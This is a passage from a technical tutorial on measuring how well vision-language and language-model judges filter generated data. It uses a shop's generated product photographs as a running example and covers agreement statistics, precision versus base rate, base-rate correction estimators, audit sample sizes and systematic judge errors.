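The conclusion depends on whether the VLM is compared with novices or experts. On creativity, the VLM could replace a novice in every run, but the paper's claim of expert-level agreement doesn't cover creativity. This result could be acceptable to a shop that would otherwise employ trained juniors, but might not be to one that would employ an art director.

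To claim that a model is equivalent to an expert, the shop also has to decide in advance how large a difference it can tolerate and then show that the real difference is smaller. Finding no significant difference is not enough. With twenty photographs, hardly any model will differ significantly from an expert, because the sample is too small to reveal the difference. The allowance in the alternative annotator test is a tolerance of this kind.

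### What comparisons with annotators have found

The results of such comparisons vary a great deal, partly because the tasks differ and partly because the researchers collected the human labels differently.

*LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested simulated users that resemble the shop's simulated customer but read text instead of looking at pictures. The paper studies advertisements placed inside a chatbot's answers. A language model receives a description of a person, the person's question and the chatbot's answer, and decides which advertisements in the answer the person would click. To check these decisions, three professional annotators at Alibaba's online shopping business, where the researchers work, were given the same information and task as the model for 200 answers containing 703 advertisements. The researchers ran each model three times and averaged the results.

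| Simulated user | Agreement with the annotators' majority | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.3% | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77.8% | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.9% | 0.54 |

The simulated users agree with people well above chance, as Zhao and colleagues conclude, but less often than people agree with each other. All three annotators gave the same answer on 95.3% of the advertisements. On the rest, one disagreed with the other two, so two annotators agreed about 97% of the time on average. The best model's agreement with the annotators' majority vote was about 17 percentage points lower. Even this comparison favours the model, because it was scored against the majority vote, while the annotators were compared with each other individually. Larger models came only slightly closer to human agreement than smaller ones.

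The annotators were also guessing what an invented person would click. People rarely agree so closely on matters of taste, so the annotators may have applied similar rules about relevance. Real users might have clicked on something else. The 703 decisions aren't fully independent either, because each answer contained several advertisements, and misreading an answer could affect the decisions on all the advertisements in it.

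*SketchVLM* (Collins, Bolton and colleagues, 2026) also found that a VLM agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other, in this case when rating pictures. The researchers had several AI systems draw on images to explain their answers, for example by tracing the path of a falling ball or a route through a maze. Three people and a VLM, Gemini 3 Flash, rated the drawings from 1 to 5 using the same written guidelines. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 5 against a 1 counts sixteen times as much as a 5 against a 4. The kappa averaged 0.84 between two people and 0.51 between a person and the VLM.

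Collins and colleagues found that the VLM missed subtle errors, such as a path that cut through a wall. The gap between the VLM and the human annotators varied by task. On drawings of maze routes that really were blocked, two annotators agreed with each other at 0.80, but the third agreed with them only at about 0.5, not far above the VLM's 0.40 to 0.44. On the falling balls, all three people agreed at 0.85 or better, while the VLM stayed just above 0.5. The maze task was difficult for people too, which an average over all the tasks doesn't show.

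The VLM's mistakes didn't cancel out in the averages. People gave the drawings made with GPT-5 an average of 3.70 and those made with Nano Banana Pro, Google's image editor, 3.08. The VLM gave them 2.26 and 2.60, reversing their order. RFNet, JD.com's inspection model, exaggerated the differences between the methods but ranked them correctly.

Sahoo and Gkioxari (2026), in *Conversational Image Segmentation*, compared people's decisions with those of a VLM used to filter generated data. Their program generates requests, such as one for surfaces that can hold hot cookware, and pairs each with a mask that marks the matching parts of a photograph. The VLM accepts or rejects each pair. People also accepted or rejected pairs for the test set, and they agreed with the VLM on about 70% of them.

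Two features of the procedure make this figure hard to interpret. The annotators saw the VLM's decision as a suggested answer, which probably raised the agreement, since agreeing takes less effort than objecting. They also had to reject a correct pair if the test set already had many like it. The VLM judged each pair alone and couldn't apply this rule, which lowered the agreement. Sahoo and Gkioxari note that when the VLM accepted a pair and the person rejected it, the VLM was often right about the meaning.

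Readers also need the acceptance rates to interpret the agreement figure. If the VLM and the annotators each accepted half of the pairs, 70% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.40. If each accepted 80%, chance alone would produce 68% agreement, and kappa would be only 0.06.

People and models can also agree because neither can see the fault. In *WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu et al., 2026), AI agents write programs that simulate physical events, such as a cube falling into water. A VLM, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores how well the event appears in 20 frames from each video. The benchmark averages five of these scores, which evens out random variation but leaves any mistake the VLM makes every time. Separate calculations check the physics. One simulation of colliding billiard balls scored 99.5 out of 100 for appearance, although the recorded forces didn't account for the change in the balls' total momentum. A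 person watching the video would probably have approved it too.

Jiang and colleagues could find the error because they had the simulation's data. The shop has a similar problem with the mug whose chipped rim the generator smoothed over. If neither the annotators nor the simulated customer sees a picture of the real mug, both will accept the generated photograph, and their shared mistake will raise the measured agreement.

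### Scores that predict groups but not single items

Some filters produce a score instead of a decision. Developers often check the score by grouping items by score and seeing whether people reject fewer items in each higher-scoring group. This check doesn't show how well the score predicts decisions about individual items. In *WildDet3D*, a project on locating objects in 3D in ordinary photographs, human rejection rates fell with each higher-scoring group, but the VLM's score predicted people's decisions about individual items only weakly, with an AUC of 0.66.

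The *AUC*, or area under the curve, is the probability that a random good item scores higher than a random bad one, with a tie counting as half. A score that orders every such pair correctly has an AUC of 1, and random scores have an AUC of 0.5. At 0.66, the score orders about two in three pairs correctly. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-accept rate at every possible threshold, so the AUC doesn't depend on which threshold the developer chooses.

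Suppose the simulated customer gives each of the shop's 1,000 photographs a score from 1 to 5, with 200 photographs at each score:

| Score | Photographs | Good | Bad | Share rejected by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 180 | 90% |
| 2 | 200 | 40 | 160 | 80% |
| 3 | 200 | 60 | 140 | 70% |
| 4 | 200 | 80 | 120 | 60% |
| 5 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The rejection rate falls by ten percentage points with each step up in score, so a chart of the five groups would show a straight line. Yet the AUC is only 0.69. If the shop publishes only the photographs that score 5, half of what it publishes is bad, and it discards 200 of its 300 good photographs.

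The group averages look regular because each one combines 200 photographs, which hides the differences between individual photographs. Such a score can still be useful for comparing two large batches or for deciding which photographs a person should look at first. But a filter decides about one photograph at a time, so the shop should calculate the AUC, or the sensitivity and false-accept rate at the threshold it plans to use.

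### What a validation set needs

A *validation set* is a collection of human-labelled items that a developer uses to check the filter before relying on it. In the running example, people labelled all 1,000 photographs. In practice the shop would label a sample of a few hundred and estimate the rest, which works only if it chooses and labels the sample properly.

The photographs should be a random sample of what this generator produces for this shop. A public benchmark may contain easier faults or a different proportion of good images, and kappa changes with that proportion even if the filter's error rates don't. The 200 answers in Zhao and colleagues' test came from a varied set of language models, so agreement could differ for answers from the one system a company uses. If the shop sells both mugs and mirrors, it should check that the sample contains enough of each, because reflections may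 cause errors that don't show in the overall figures.

The sample must include photographs that the filter rejected. If the shop labels only the 410 accepted photographs, it can find that 66% of them are good, but it will miss the 30 good ones that were rejected. The shop can draw equal numbers of accepted and rejected photographs if it corrects for this afterwards. With 150 of each, the uncorrected figures would be about 93% for sensitivity and 26% for the false-accept rate, when the true values are 90% and 20%. To correct them, the shop counts each accepted photograph in the sample as 410/150 photographs and each rejected one as 590/150.

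The annotators should label the photographs in shuffled order and without seeing the model's answers, so that they can't guess an answer from a photograph's place in the list. They should have whatever information the decision requires, such as the price or a picture of the real product. If the simulated customer doesn't receive the same information, some of the disagreement will come from that gap rather than from poor judgement. At least three people should label each photograph, so that the shop can measure their agreement with one another and run the alternative annotator test.

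A larger set gives more precise estimates. A random sample of 300 photographs would contain about 90 good ones and 210 bad ones. The shop could then estimate the sensitivity to within about 6 percentage points and the false-accept rate to within about 5, at 95% confidence. With 100 photographs, only about 30 would be good, and the margin for the sensitivity would grow to about 11 points. The number of photographs with the rarer label limits the precision, so a shop whose generator makes few good photographs has to label more photographs in total.

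The shop should keep the photographs it uses to improve the prompt separate from those it uses for the final check. If it tries twenty wordings on the same 300 photographs and keeps the best, that wording's lead will be partly luck, and its score will probably fall on new photographs. The final check should also leave out any photographs used as examples in the prompt, because the model has already seen their labels. After a change to the generator, the model or the prompt, the shop needs fresh labels, because the old ones were collected for a filter or a stream of photographs that it no longer uses.

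## How wrong decisions change the data that is kept

The shop publishes the 410 photographs that the simulated customer accepted, and 270 of them are good. The *precision of the kept set*, the share of accepted items that are good, is therefore 66%. Before filtering, 30% of the photographs were good, so the filter more than doubled that share, but about a third of the published photographs are still bad.

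### Why precision depends on the base rate

Three rates determine the precision: the base rate (π), the sensitivity (s) and the false-accept rate (f). Of everything the generator makes, a share πs is good and accepted, and a share (1 − π)f is bad and accepted:

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

For the shop, this is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 66%.

Suppose the shop improves its generator until 80% of the photographs are good, but does not change the filter. The filter's error rates stay the same, but the generator makes far fewer bad photographs for it to let through. The table compares this generator with the original one and the poor one from the discussion of kappa, each making 1,000 photographs.

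| Base rate | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Precision | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 190 | 19% | 80.5% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 270 | 140 | 66% | 83% | 0.63 |
| 80% | 720 | 40 | 95% | 88% | 0.65 |

Between the last two rows, kappa barely changes, but the share of bad photographs in the kept set falls from 34% to 5%. The same can happen when the generator stays fixed and the filter changes. The inspector and customer prompts have nearly equal kappas, but the inspector prompt keeps 195 good photographs and 35 bad ones, a precision of 85%. Agreement with human annotators is therefore not enough to show that the kept data is good.

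*Youden's J* is the sensitivity minus the false-accept rate. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for rating model judges because it doesn't change with the base rate. It therefore describes the filter better than kappa does, but, like kappa, it doesn't give the precision. The customer prompt has a higher J than the inspector prompt (0.70 versus 0.60), even though the inspector prompt's kept set is cleaner.

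Passing the filter multiplies the odds that a photograph is good by s/f, so precision depends on that ratio. It is 4.5 for the customer prompt and 13 for the inspector prompt. With the original generator, the odds start at 3 to 7, and reaching 95% precision, or odds of 19 to 1, would require a ratio of about 44. If the sensitivity stayed at 90%, the false-accept rate would have to fall from 20% to 2%, and improving the generator may well be easier.

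### What each kind of mistake costs

The customer prompt produces 140 false accepts and 30 false rejects, while the inspector prompt produces 35 false accepts and 105 false rejects. Switching to the inspector prompt therefore avoids 105 false accepts but adds 75 false rejects. This reduces the total harm if a false accept does more than about 0.7 times (75/105) as much harm as a false reject, which depends on what the data is for.

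False accepts can badly distort the scores from a test set. Suppose the shop uses the kept photographs to test a program that detects faulty photographs, and treats every kept one as free of faults. With the customer prompt's 410 photographs, a perfect detector would flag the 140 bad ones and score 66%, while a useless detector that never flags anything would score 100%. Collecting more photographs with the same filter wouldn't help, because about a third of the new ones would be bad too. False rejects only raise the number of photographs the shop has to generate for each good one it keeps, which is 3.7 with the customer prompt and 5.1 with the inspector prompt.

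Scattered false accepts do less harm in a training set, while each good photograph discarded leaves one fewer example to train on. If a false accept does a quarter as much harm as a false reject, the customer prompt's mistakes do as much harm as 65 false rejects, and the inspector prompt's as much as 114. This reasoning fails if the false accepts share a fault, because the model can then learn it.

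Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, were building a test and deliberately tolerated many false rejects. Their program writes questions for testing search systems on financial reports, laws and patents. A language model first filters the facts that the program extracts from the documents, and later filters the questions that the program writes from those facts. Eight researchers checked 240 items from each stage, half of which the model had kept and half of which it had discarded. The results for the facts were:

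| Researchers' decision | Model kept | Model discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 112 | 51 |
| Bad | 8 | 69 |

The model caught 69 of the 77 bad facts in the sample, but 51 of the 120 facts it discarded were good. Of the questions, 59 of the 120 discarded were good and 12 of the 120 kept were bad. Cho and Lee argue that losing some valid content is better than keeping flawed questions, which would directly compromise the test. They report that the filters missed only 4.2% of items, which is 20 bad items out of all 480 checked. Someone who uses the data needs to know what share of the kept items are bad, which is 20 of 240, or 8.3%.

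The sample doesn't show what share of all good facts the filter keeps (its sensitivity), because the researchers drew equal numbers of kept and discarded items. If the filter normally keeps 90% of all facts, the same error shares mean that it keeps about 95% of the good ones. If it normally keeps 30%, it keeps about 48% of the good ones. Any report of a filter's errors should therefore include its acceptance rate in normal use.

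### Checking the rejected items

People who check only what a filter accepted can find items it wrongly accepted, but none that it wrongly rejected. *ShopMind* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generated 7,200 simulated shopping trips, each with a record of the shopper's beliefs, doubts and intentions. Of these, 6,550 passed fixed rules. A language model then scored these for qualities such as whether the purchase suited the shopping task, and accepted 5,100. People reviewed all 5,100 and kept 5,000.

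The review shows that 98% of the trips the model accepted were good by the reviewers' standard. It did not measure how many of the 1,450 rejected trips were good, so the 98% figure does not determine the model's sensitivity. Sensitivity would be 100% if all the rejected trips were bad, 87% if half were good, and 78% if all were good. In the last case, rejecting trips at random would have produced nearly the same dataset.

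*SimInter* (Shahabi, Roshandel and colleagues, 2026) checked for both wrongly excluded and wrongly kept answers. A language model answered interview questions about films as a particular real person, using that person's earlier conversations. A second model audited the answers and excluded those with serious problems, such as praise for a film the person had said they hadn't seen. Three of the researchers, without knowing the audit's decisions, then judged 35 excluded answers, 35 that were flagged but kept, and 35 that were kept without a flag. By majority vote, 4 of the 35 exclusions were wrong, and 1 of the 70 kept answers should have been excluded.

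The 105 answers gave 95% agreement on whether to keep or exclude, but Shahabi and colleagues warn that this figure doesn't estimate accuracy over all the answers. The 300 interviews contained about 1,500 answers, and the audit excluded 196. If 4 in 35 exclusions are wrong, about 22 of those answers were wrongly excluded. The one answer that was wrongly kept came from the unflagged group, which contains between 800 and 1,300 answers, so a rate of 1 in 35 would mean roughly 24 to 37 such mistakes. That estimate is weak because it rests on a single case. Still, a lower error rate can produce more bad data when it applies to a much larger group.

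The simplest design is to label a random sample before filtering. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) did this for a program that generates pairs of conversations between a user and an AI agent. In each pair, one conversation is meant to be better than the other on a quality such as friendliness, and the pair is good if most annotators prefer that conversation. Two language models check each pair in turn, and either can discard it. Filtering raised the share of good pairs from 73% to 85%.

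The counts behind these percentages show that the improvement came with a loss of good pairs. Annotators found 110 good pairs among 150 first attempts. The filter kept 104 pairs, 88 of them good, and discarded 46, 22 of them good. Its sensitivity was 80% and its false-accept rate 40%. The second model discarded ten pairs that the first had passed, eight of them good, and raised precision only from 84.2% to 84.6%. Ten pairs are too few to reject the second check, but a developer who looked only at the kept pairs would have had no reason to question it.

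Sampling records before filtering is not enough to measure wrong rejections if another model supplies the labels. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), which filters generated records of AI agents at work, took 100 random records from before the filtering step and had both the original judge, GLM-5.2, and GPT-6 Sol judge them. The two models agreed on 91% of the records, so the choice between them made little difference, but their agreement doesn't show how many good records either would discard.

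### Rejects that are not random

The simulated customer's 30 false rejects may be mostly unusual photographs rather than a random tenth of the good ones, in which case the dataset loses variety as well as size. Suppose 60 of the 300 good photographs have an unusual style, and the filter accepts 36 of them and 234 of the 240 conventional ones. Its overall sensitivity is still 90% and its precision is still 66%, but the unusual share of the good photographs falls from 20% before filtering to 13% after it. To notice this, the shop has to calculate the sensitivity for each style separately.

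In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) measured such an effect in the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a widely used image filter. This small model scores how attractive each image is, and developers used it to select training images for early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Taylor and colleagues ran it on about 330,000 works of art. Developers often use a threshold of 6 or 6.5, and the table shows how many paintings in one collection would pass at 6.

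| Type of painting | Images | Scored 6 or more | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscape | 4,602 | 2,151 | 47% |
| Realism | 10,733 | 4,155 | 39% |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 210 | 9% |
| Pop art | 1,483 | 33 | 2% |
| Abstract painting | 4,968 | 0 | 0% |

The predictor gave a score of 6 or higher to 21% of the images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art's European paintings department, but to none of the 6,191 images from its department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. It scores flat, figurative pictures higher than photographs of objects, which may explain part of that gap.

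Taylor and colleagues also examined web images that the predictor had already selected at a low threshold. Raising the threshold to 6.5 favoured images whose captions mention women and removed a disproportionate number of those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people. The predictor was trained mainly on scores from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. These figures show that a threshold based on one group's taste can remove a whole style, but they don't measure false rejects, because there are no human reference labels for whether an abstract painting is good or bad.

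A filter that rejects some groups more often than others can undo the balance built into the generated data. *SynthFaces* (Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues, 2026) generated 28,000 faces with age groups, races and genders in equal proportions. It removed images with extreme colour or contrast statistics, then had several VLMs vote on whether each face had visible defects and matched its intended age, race and gender, and finally removed faces that were too similar to others. About 15,000 remained.

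Filtering improved the images on a standard quality measure, but the groups were no longer the same size. Karpukhin and colleagues measured the imbalance with the *KL divergence*, which is 0 when all groups are the same size. For age, it rose from 0.0001 to 0.12. With only two groups and natural logarithms, 0.12 would mean a split of about 74 to 26. The imbalance for race and gender also rose but stayed below 0.01. The dataset was still far more even than collections of real photographs. The published figures don't separate the VLMs' effect from that of the other two filters.

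Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the change to faulty images being more common in some groups than in others. A filter can therefore unbalance a dataset without making any mistakes. If the generator draws old faces badly, the filter should reject the bad ones, and the developer should generate more old faces. If the filter mistakes wrinkles for defects, the developer should fix the filter. Comparing each group's share of the dataset before and after filtering reveals the imbalance in both cases, but the developer needs human labels on the rejected faces to tell which case it is.

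Text filters can have similar biases. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) tested standard quality filters on comments by people and by language models, and found that the filters favour structured text full of facts and leave too little social conversation.

Filtering doesn't always reduce variety, though. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), a language model kept 23,905 of the 31,777 questions and answers that a program had generated about German law. According to the paper, the model mostly removed errors and repetition, and did not suppress the rare questions that combine several sections of the law. The model checked each question against the text of a statute, which depends less on taste than judging whether a customer would like a picture.

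### Recovering the base rate from the acceptance rate

A developer may want to know how good a generator is without labelling its output each time. The acceptance rate is a tempting substitute, but the simulated customer accepts 41% of the shop's photographs when only 30% are good. The acceptance rate (a) mixes correct and false accepts:

a = πs + (1 − π)f

Solving for the base rate gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

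π = (a − f) / (s − f)

For the shop, (0.41 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.30, which is the true base rate. If a new generator has an acceptance rate of 76%, the same calculation gives 80%. An acceptance rate below 20% would give a negative result, a sign that chance or a change in the filter's error rates has made the estimate wrong.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to language models that mark answers as right or wrong. They show that the uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is low, and too low when the true rate is high. For the shop's filter, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out at a base rate of two-thirds. The uncorrected acceptance rate also understates progress, so if the base rate rises from 30% to 80%, the acceptance rate rises only from 41% to 76%.

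The correction relies on estimates of s and f, which have errors of their own. Lee and colleagues include these errors in the confidence interval. Before some adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected estimate is:

[ a(1 − a)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of items that only the model has judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good items in the human-labelled sample. Judging more items with the model shrinks only the first term. The denominator is the square of Youden's J, so halving J from the shop's 0.70 to 0.35 would double the width of the interval, even if the numerator stayed the same.

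In simulations with 1,000 model decisions and 200 human labels, the corrected 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. An interval calculated from the model's decisions alone almost never contained it, except at a few true values. Lee and colleagues also tested the method on human votes between chatbot answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The corrected intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

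A developer who has human labels could also ignore the model and count how many of the labelled items are good. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction gives a more precise answer than counting. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad items has to be right more than 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, when half the items are good. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark, but none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on the chatbot votes. The shop's simulated customer isn't accurate enough either.

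The correction is more useful when the human labels come from an earlier batch. Counting the good photographs in last month's sample doesn't measure this month's base rate, but last month's s and f may still apply. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate remains valid when the base rate changes, as long as the error rates stay the same.

That condition can easily fail when the generator changes. Suppose a new generator makes as many bad photographs as the old one, but they look more convincing, so the false-accept rate rises from 20% to 35%. The acceptance rate becomes 51.5%. With the old error rates, the formula gives a base rate of 45%, so the shop would think the generator had improved by 15 percentage points when it hadn't improved.

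Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which this kind of mistake reversed a comparison. He compared two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions, with other models judging the answers. Gemma was truly ahead by 4.8 percentage points. The judges were much worse at recognising Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's, so error rates shared between the two models fit neither one. The uncorrected scores put Gemma about 12 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 22 to 33 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie.

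On mathematics questions the two models were practically tied, and Youden's J did not differ significantly between them, but the shared correction still produced a false lead of 6 to 9 points. Fiedler therefore asks researchers to measure the judge's error rates separately for each model they compare. He also asks them to report those rates with intervals, along with the size of the labelled sample and whether they corrected the result. If J is low or differs between the models, he advises weakening the claim instead of looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

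### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that a small set of human labels gives an imprecise estimate, while a large set of model labels gives a biased one. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two by taking the estimate from the model's decisions on the whole batch and correcting it by the average difference between human and model decisions on a small random sample.

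Suppose the shop generates 10,000 photographs, and the simulated customer accepts 41% of them. People label a random 300 and accept 30%, while the simulated customer accepts 41% of the same 300. The simulated customer's acceptance rate is therefore 11 points too high, so the corrected rate for all 10,000 photographs is 41% minus 11 points, or 30%. This correction doesn't require separate estimates of the sensitivity and the false-accept rate.

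A refined version, PPI++, gives the model's decisions a weight (λ):

estimate = human acceptance in the sample + λ × (model acceptance in the batch − model acceptance in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method. PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and for the shop the best value is about 0.6. Suppose the random 300 happen to contain too many good photographs, so that people accept 32% and the simulated customer accepts 42.7%. The simulated customer accepts only 41% of the whole batch, which suggests the sample was a little better than average. The formula therefore lowers the estimate from 32% to 31%, closer to the true 30%. As a judge gets worse, λ approaches zero and the estimate relies more on the human labels, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimate becomes unstable.

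For these 10,000 photographs and 300 human labels, the methods have the following margins of error at 95% confidence:

| Method | Expected estimate of the base rate | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, uncorrected | 41% | ±1 |
| Human labels alone | 30% | ±5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 30% | ±6 |
| PPI++ | 30% | ±4 |

The uncorrected rate has the smallest margin of error but is wrong by 11 points. PPI++ is about as precise as 500 human labels alone, so with the simulated customer the shop needs about 200 fewer human labels. That is a modest reduction for 10,000 model decisions, and a more accurate model would reduce the number further.

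Prediction-powered inference needs human labels from the batch being estimated. If the shop reused the 11-point correction after the base rate rose to 80%, it would subtract 11 points from the new acceptance rate of 76% and get 65%. Rogan–Gladen would give the correct 80%, provided the error rates hadn't changed. PPI++ is the better choice when the shop has fresh random labels. If it has only old labels, it has to use Rogan–Gladen and rely on the old error rates.

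Both methods correct a figure for the whole batch, but neither identifies the bad photographs. The 140 false accepts therefore stay in the shop's dataset, even if the shop estimates their share accurately.

### How many items to audit

An *audit sample* is a random sample of accepted and rejected items that people label to estimate the filter's errors. The margin of error for a share p estimated from n labels is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) at 95% confidence. If the shop labels 200 photographs from a long stream of accepted ones and finds 66% good, the margin is about ±7 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, so it would be about ±13 points with 50 labels and ±3 with 800.

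This formula fails when the sample contains no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. If a share e of the accepted items is bad, the probability that n random ones are all good is (1 − e)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when e is about 3/n, so a sample of n items with no errors shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below roughly 3/n. If a shop checks 200 accepted photographs and finds no bad ones, this limit is 1.5%. To promise less than 1%, it needs 300 with no bad ones. In the *SimInter* check, none of the 35 flagged but kept answers should have been excluded, but the error rate in that group could still be 8 or 9%.

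The shop needs to sample the rejected photographs separately. Of the 590 photographs that the simulated customer rejected, 30 (5%) are good. In a sample of 200 rejects from a long stream, the shop would find about 10 good ones, with a margin of ±3 percentage points. The simulated customer would therefore lose between 12 and 48 good photographs for every 590 it rejects, and its sensitivity would be between 85% and 96%.

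A filter that rejects nearly everything needs a larger sample of rejects. If it accepts 500 of 10,000 items and a sample of 200 rejects contains no good ones, there could still be about 140 good items among the 9,500 rejects. That could be more than a fifth of all the good items.

These sample sizes are for the overall rates. If the sensitivity for unusual photographs is around 60%, the shop needs labels on about 90 good unusual photographs to estimate it to within 10 points. Only 60 of every 1,000 generated photographs are both good and unusual, so a random sample would need 1,500 photographs. If the shop can recognise the unusual style before labelling, for instance from the instruction it gave the generator, it can sample unusual photographs separately and label far fewer.

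All these calculations assume that the sample is random and that the filter behaves the same way throughout. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which studies partial human audits of model verdicts, makes the same assumptions. It lists noisy human labels and changes in the data among the problems it doesn't fully model. If annotators wrongly call 2% of good photographs bad, a perfect filter will appear to have a 2% error rate however many photographs they label.

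## Systematic errors of vision-language judges

The simulated customer accepted 140 of the 700 bad photographs, and this 20% false-accept rate could arise in two ways. The model might accept each bad photograph with a probability of 20%, in which case a second run would accept a largely different set. Or it might accept the same 140 every time because they share a fault that it doesn't detect.

Repeated votes reduce random mistakes. If the shop asks about each photograph three times and follows the majority, the false-accept rate falls from 20% to 10%, and sensitivity rises from 90% to 97%. Systematic mistakes remain, because the same 140 photographs pass in every run. Generating and judging ten times as many photographs doesn't help either, because ten times as many with the undetected fault pass.

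To find out which kind of mistake dominates, the shop can run the filter twice on photographs that people have labelled bad. If the mistakes were purely random, the runs would disagree on 32% of the photographs (2 × 0.20 × 0.80). If they disagree on only 2%, nearly all the false accepts are systematic. Many developers set a model to always give its most probable answer, which makes it repeat itself even when it is uncertain. For this test, the shop should instead let the model sample its answers, or crop the photographs slightly differently for each run.

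### Missed fine defects

Pinterest generates new backgrounds for advertisers' product photographs. *Pinterest Canvas* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that VLMs can screen images cheaply but don't consistently detect subtle defects or changes to the product, though it gives no error rate for them. At Pinterest, two trained people review each image independently, and the image counts as defective if either of them finds a fault.

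A filter that overlooks changes to the product can let through many faulty images. When Wang and colleagues compared generators on 996 products, reviewers found a fault in the product itself, typically a changed colour or an invented extension, in 47% of the images from GPT-Image 1.5 and 25% of those from Nano Banana. The figure was 16% for Pinterest's own system, which leaves less for a judge to catch because it pastes the original cut-out of the product back over the generated picture.

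One likely cause is that a VLM converts a picture into a limited number of numerical summaries of small patches. A chip a few pixels wide, which a person could see by zooming in, may leave little trace in these summaries.

*3D-DefectBench* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a better set-up helps VLM judges. Five trained annotators rotated and zoomed 1,006 generated 3D objects from the games company Roblox and marked nine kinds of defect. The VLMs received a single image combining several views of each object. The researchers tested eight VLMs on all 84 combinations of three sets of camera views, seven kinds of visual input (such as colour, depth or both) and four prompts, which ranged from one-sentence definitions to a detailed checklist.

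The researchers measured agreement with the annotators using the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On shape defects, the gap between best and worst was about 0.17 for VLMs, but only 0.02 for camera views, 0.02 for inputs and 0.01 for prompts. Fourteen views were no better than six. Detailed rubrics helped a little on the harder shape defects, while removing colour made the results worse. GPT-6 Astra, which they added later, did best but reached only 0.30 on shape and 0.17 on surface texture.

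These averages hide errors in opposite directions. The table shows results for 12 VLMs with the best of the 84 set-ups.

| Defect | Objects that have it | Defects the VLMs found | VLM reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur or grain | 82% | 31% | 89% |
| Misplaced or overlapping texture | 55% | 19% | 56% |
| Fused or incomplete parts | 27% | 27% | 39% |
| Missing parts | 6% | 35% | 14% |

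The VLMs missed four in five misplaced textures, but six in seven of their reports of missing parts were false alarms. A stricter overall threshold would catch more misplaced textures but also raise more false alarms about missing parts. Some of the misses may be the annotators' mistakes, since people agreed poorly about texture. But on objects where two expert 3D artists agreed, the VLMs still found only 25% of the misplaced textures.

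Severe defects were only a little easier to find. The VLMs found 36% of all defects and 43% of those that most annotators had marked as major. (The paper's text puts the second figure at roughly nine-tenths, but its table gives 43%.)

A large sample doesn't cancel such errors. Zhao and colleagues compared two generators on 462 shared prompts. By the human labels, the generators differed significantly on six of the nine defects. The best VLMs agreed with the human labels about which generator was worse on five of those six, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one, and Mistral Small on none.

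The shop can test for missed defects by planting them. It takes photographs that people have accepted, edits them to add a chip, a wrong colour or an extra handle at several sizes, and counts how many of each kind the filter catches. The results from *3D-DefectBench* suggest trying a stronger model before adding views. The study didn't vary the resolution, so it doesn't show whether enlarged crops of the product would help. To detect altered products, the judge needs a picture of the real one. Such a picture was also the most valuable extra input to JD.com's inspection model.

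### Preference for typical images

A judge can also overlook a fault because the picture resembles something familiar. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asked VLMs to count parts, such as an animal's legs, in pictures of well-known things. The models were right every time on unmodified pictures and 17% of the time on altered ones. Most wrong answers gave the usual number, so the models seem to have relied on prior knowledge instead of counting. Newer models may do better, but a cabinet with a fifth leg poses the same difficulty.

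*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tests whether judges prefer a typical image to a correct one. Each test has a description and two generated images, and a judge passes if it gives the correct image the higher score. In one test, the description is of an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. Other pairs contrast a bean bag with a chair, or a golf cart with a car.

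| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of human annotators | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 27% | 38% | 32% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |

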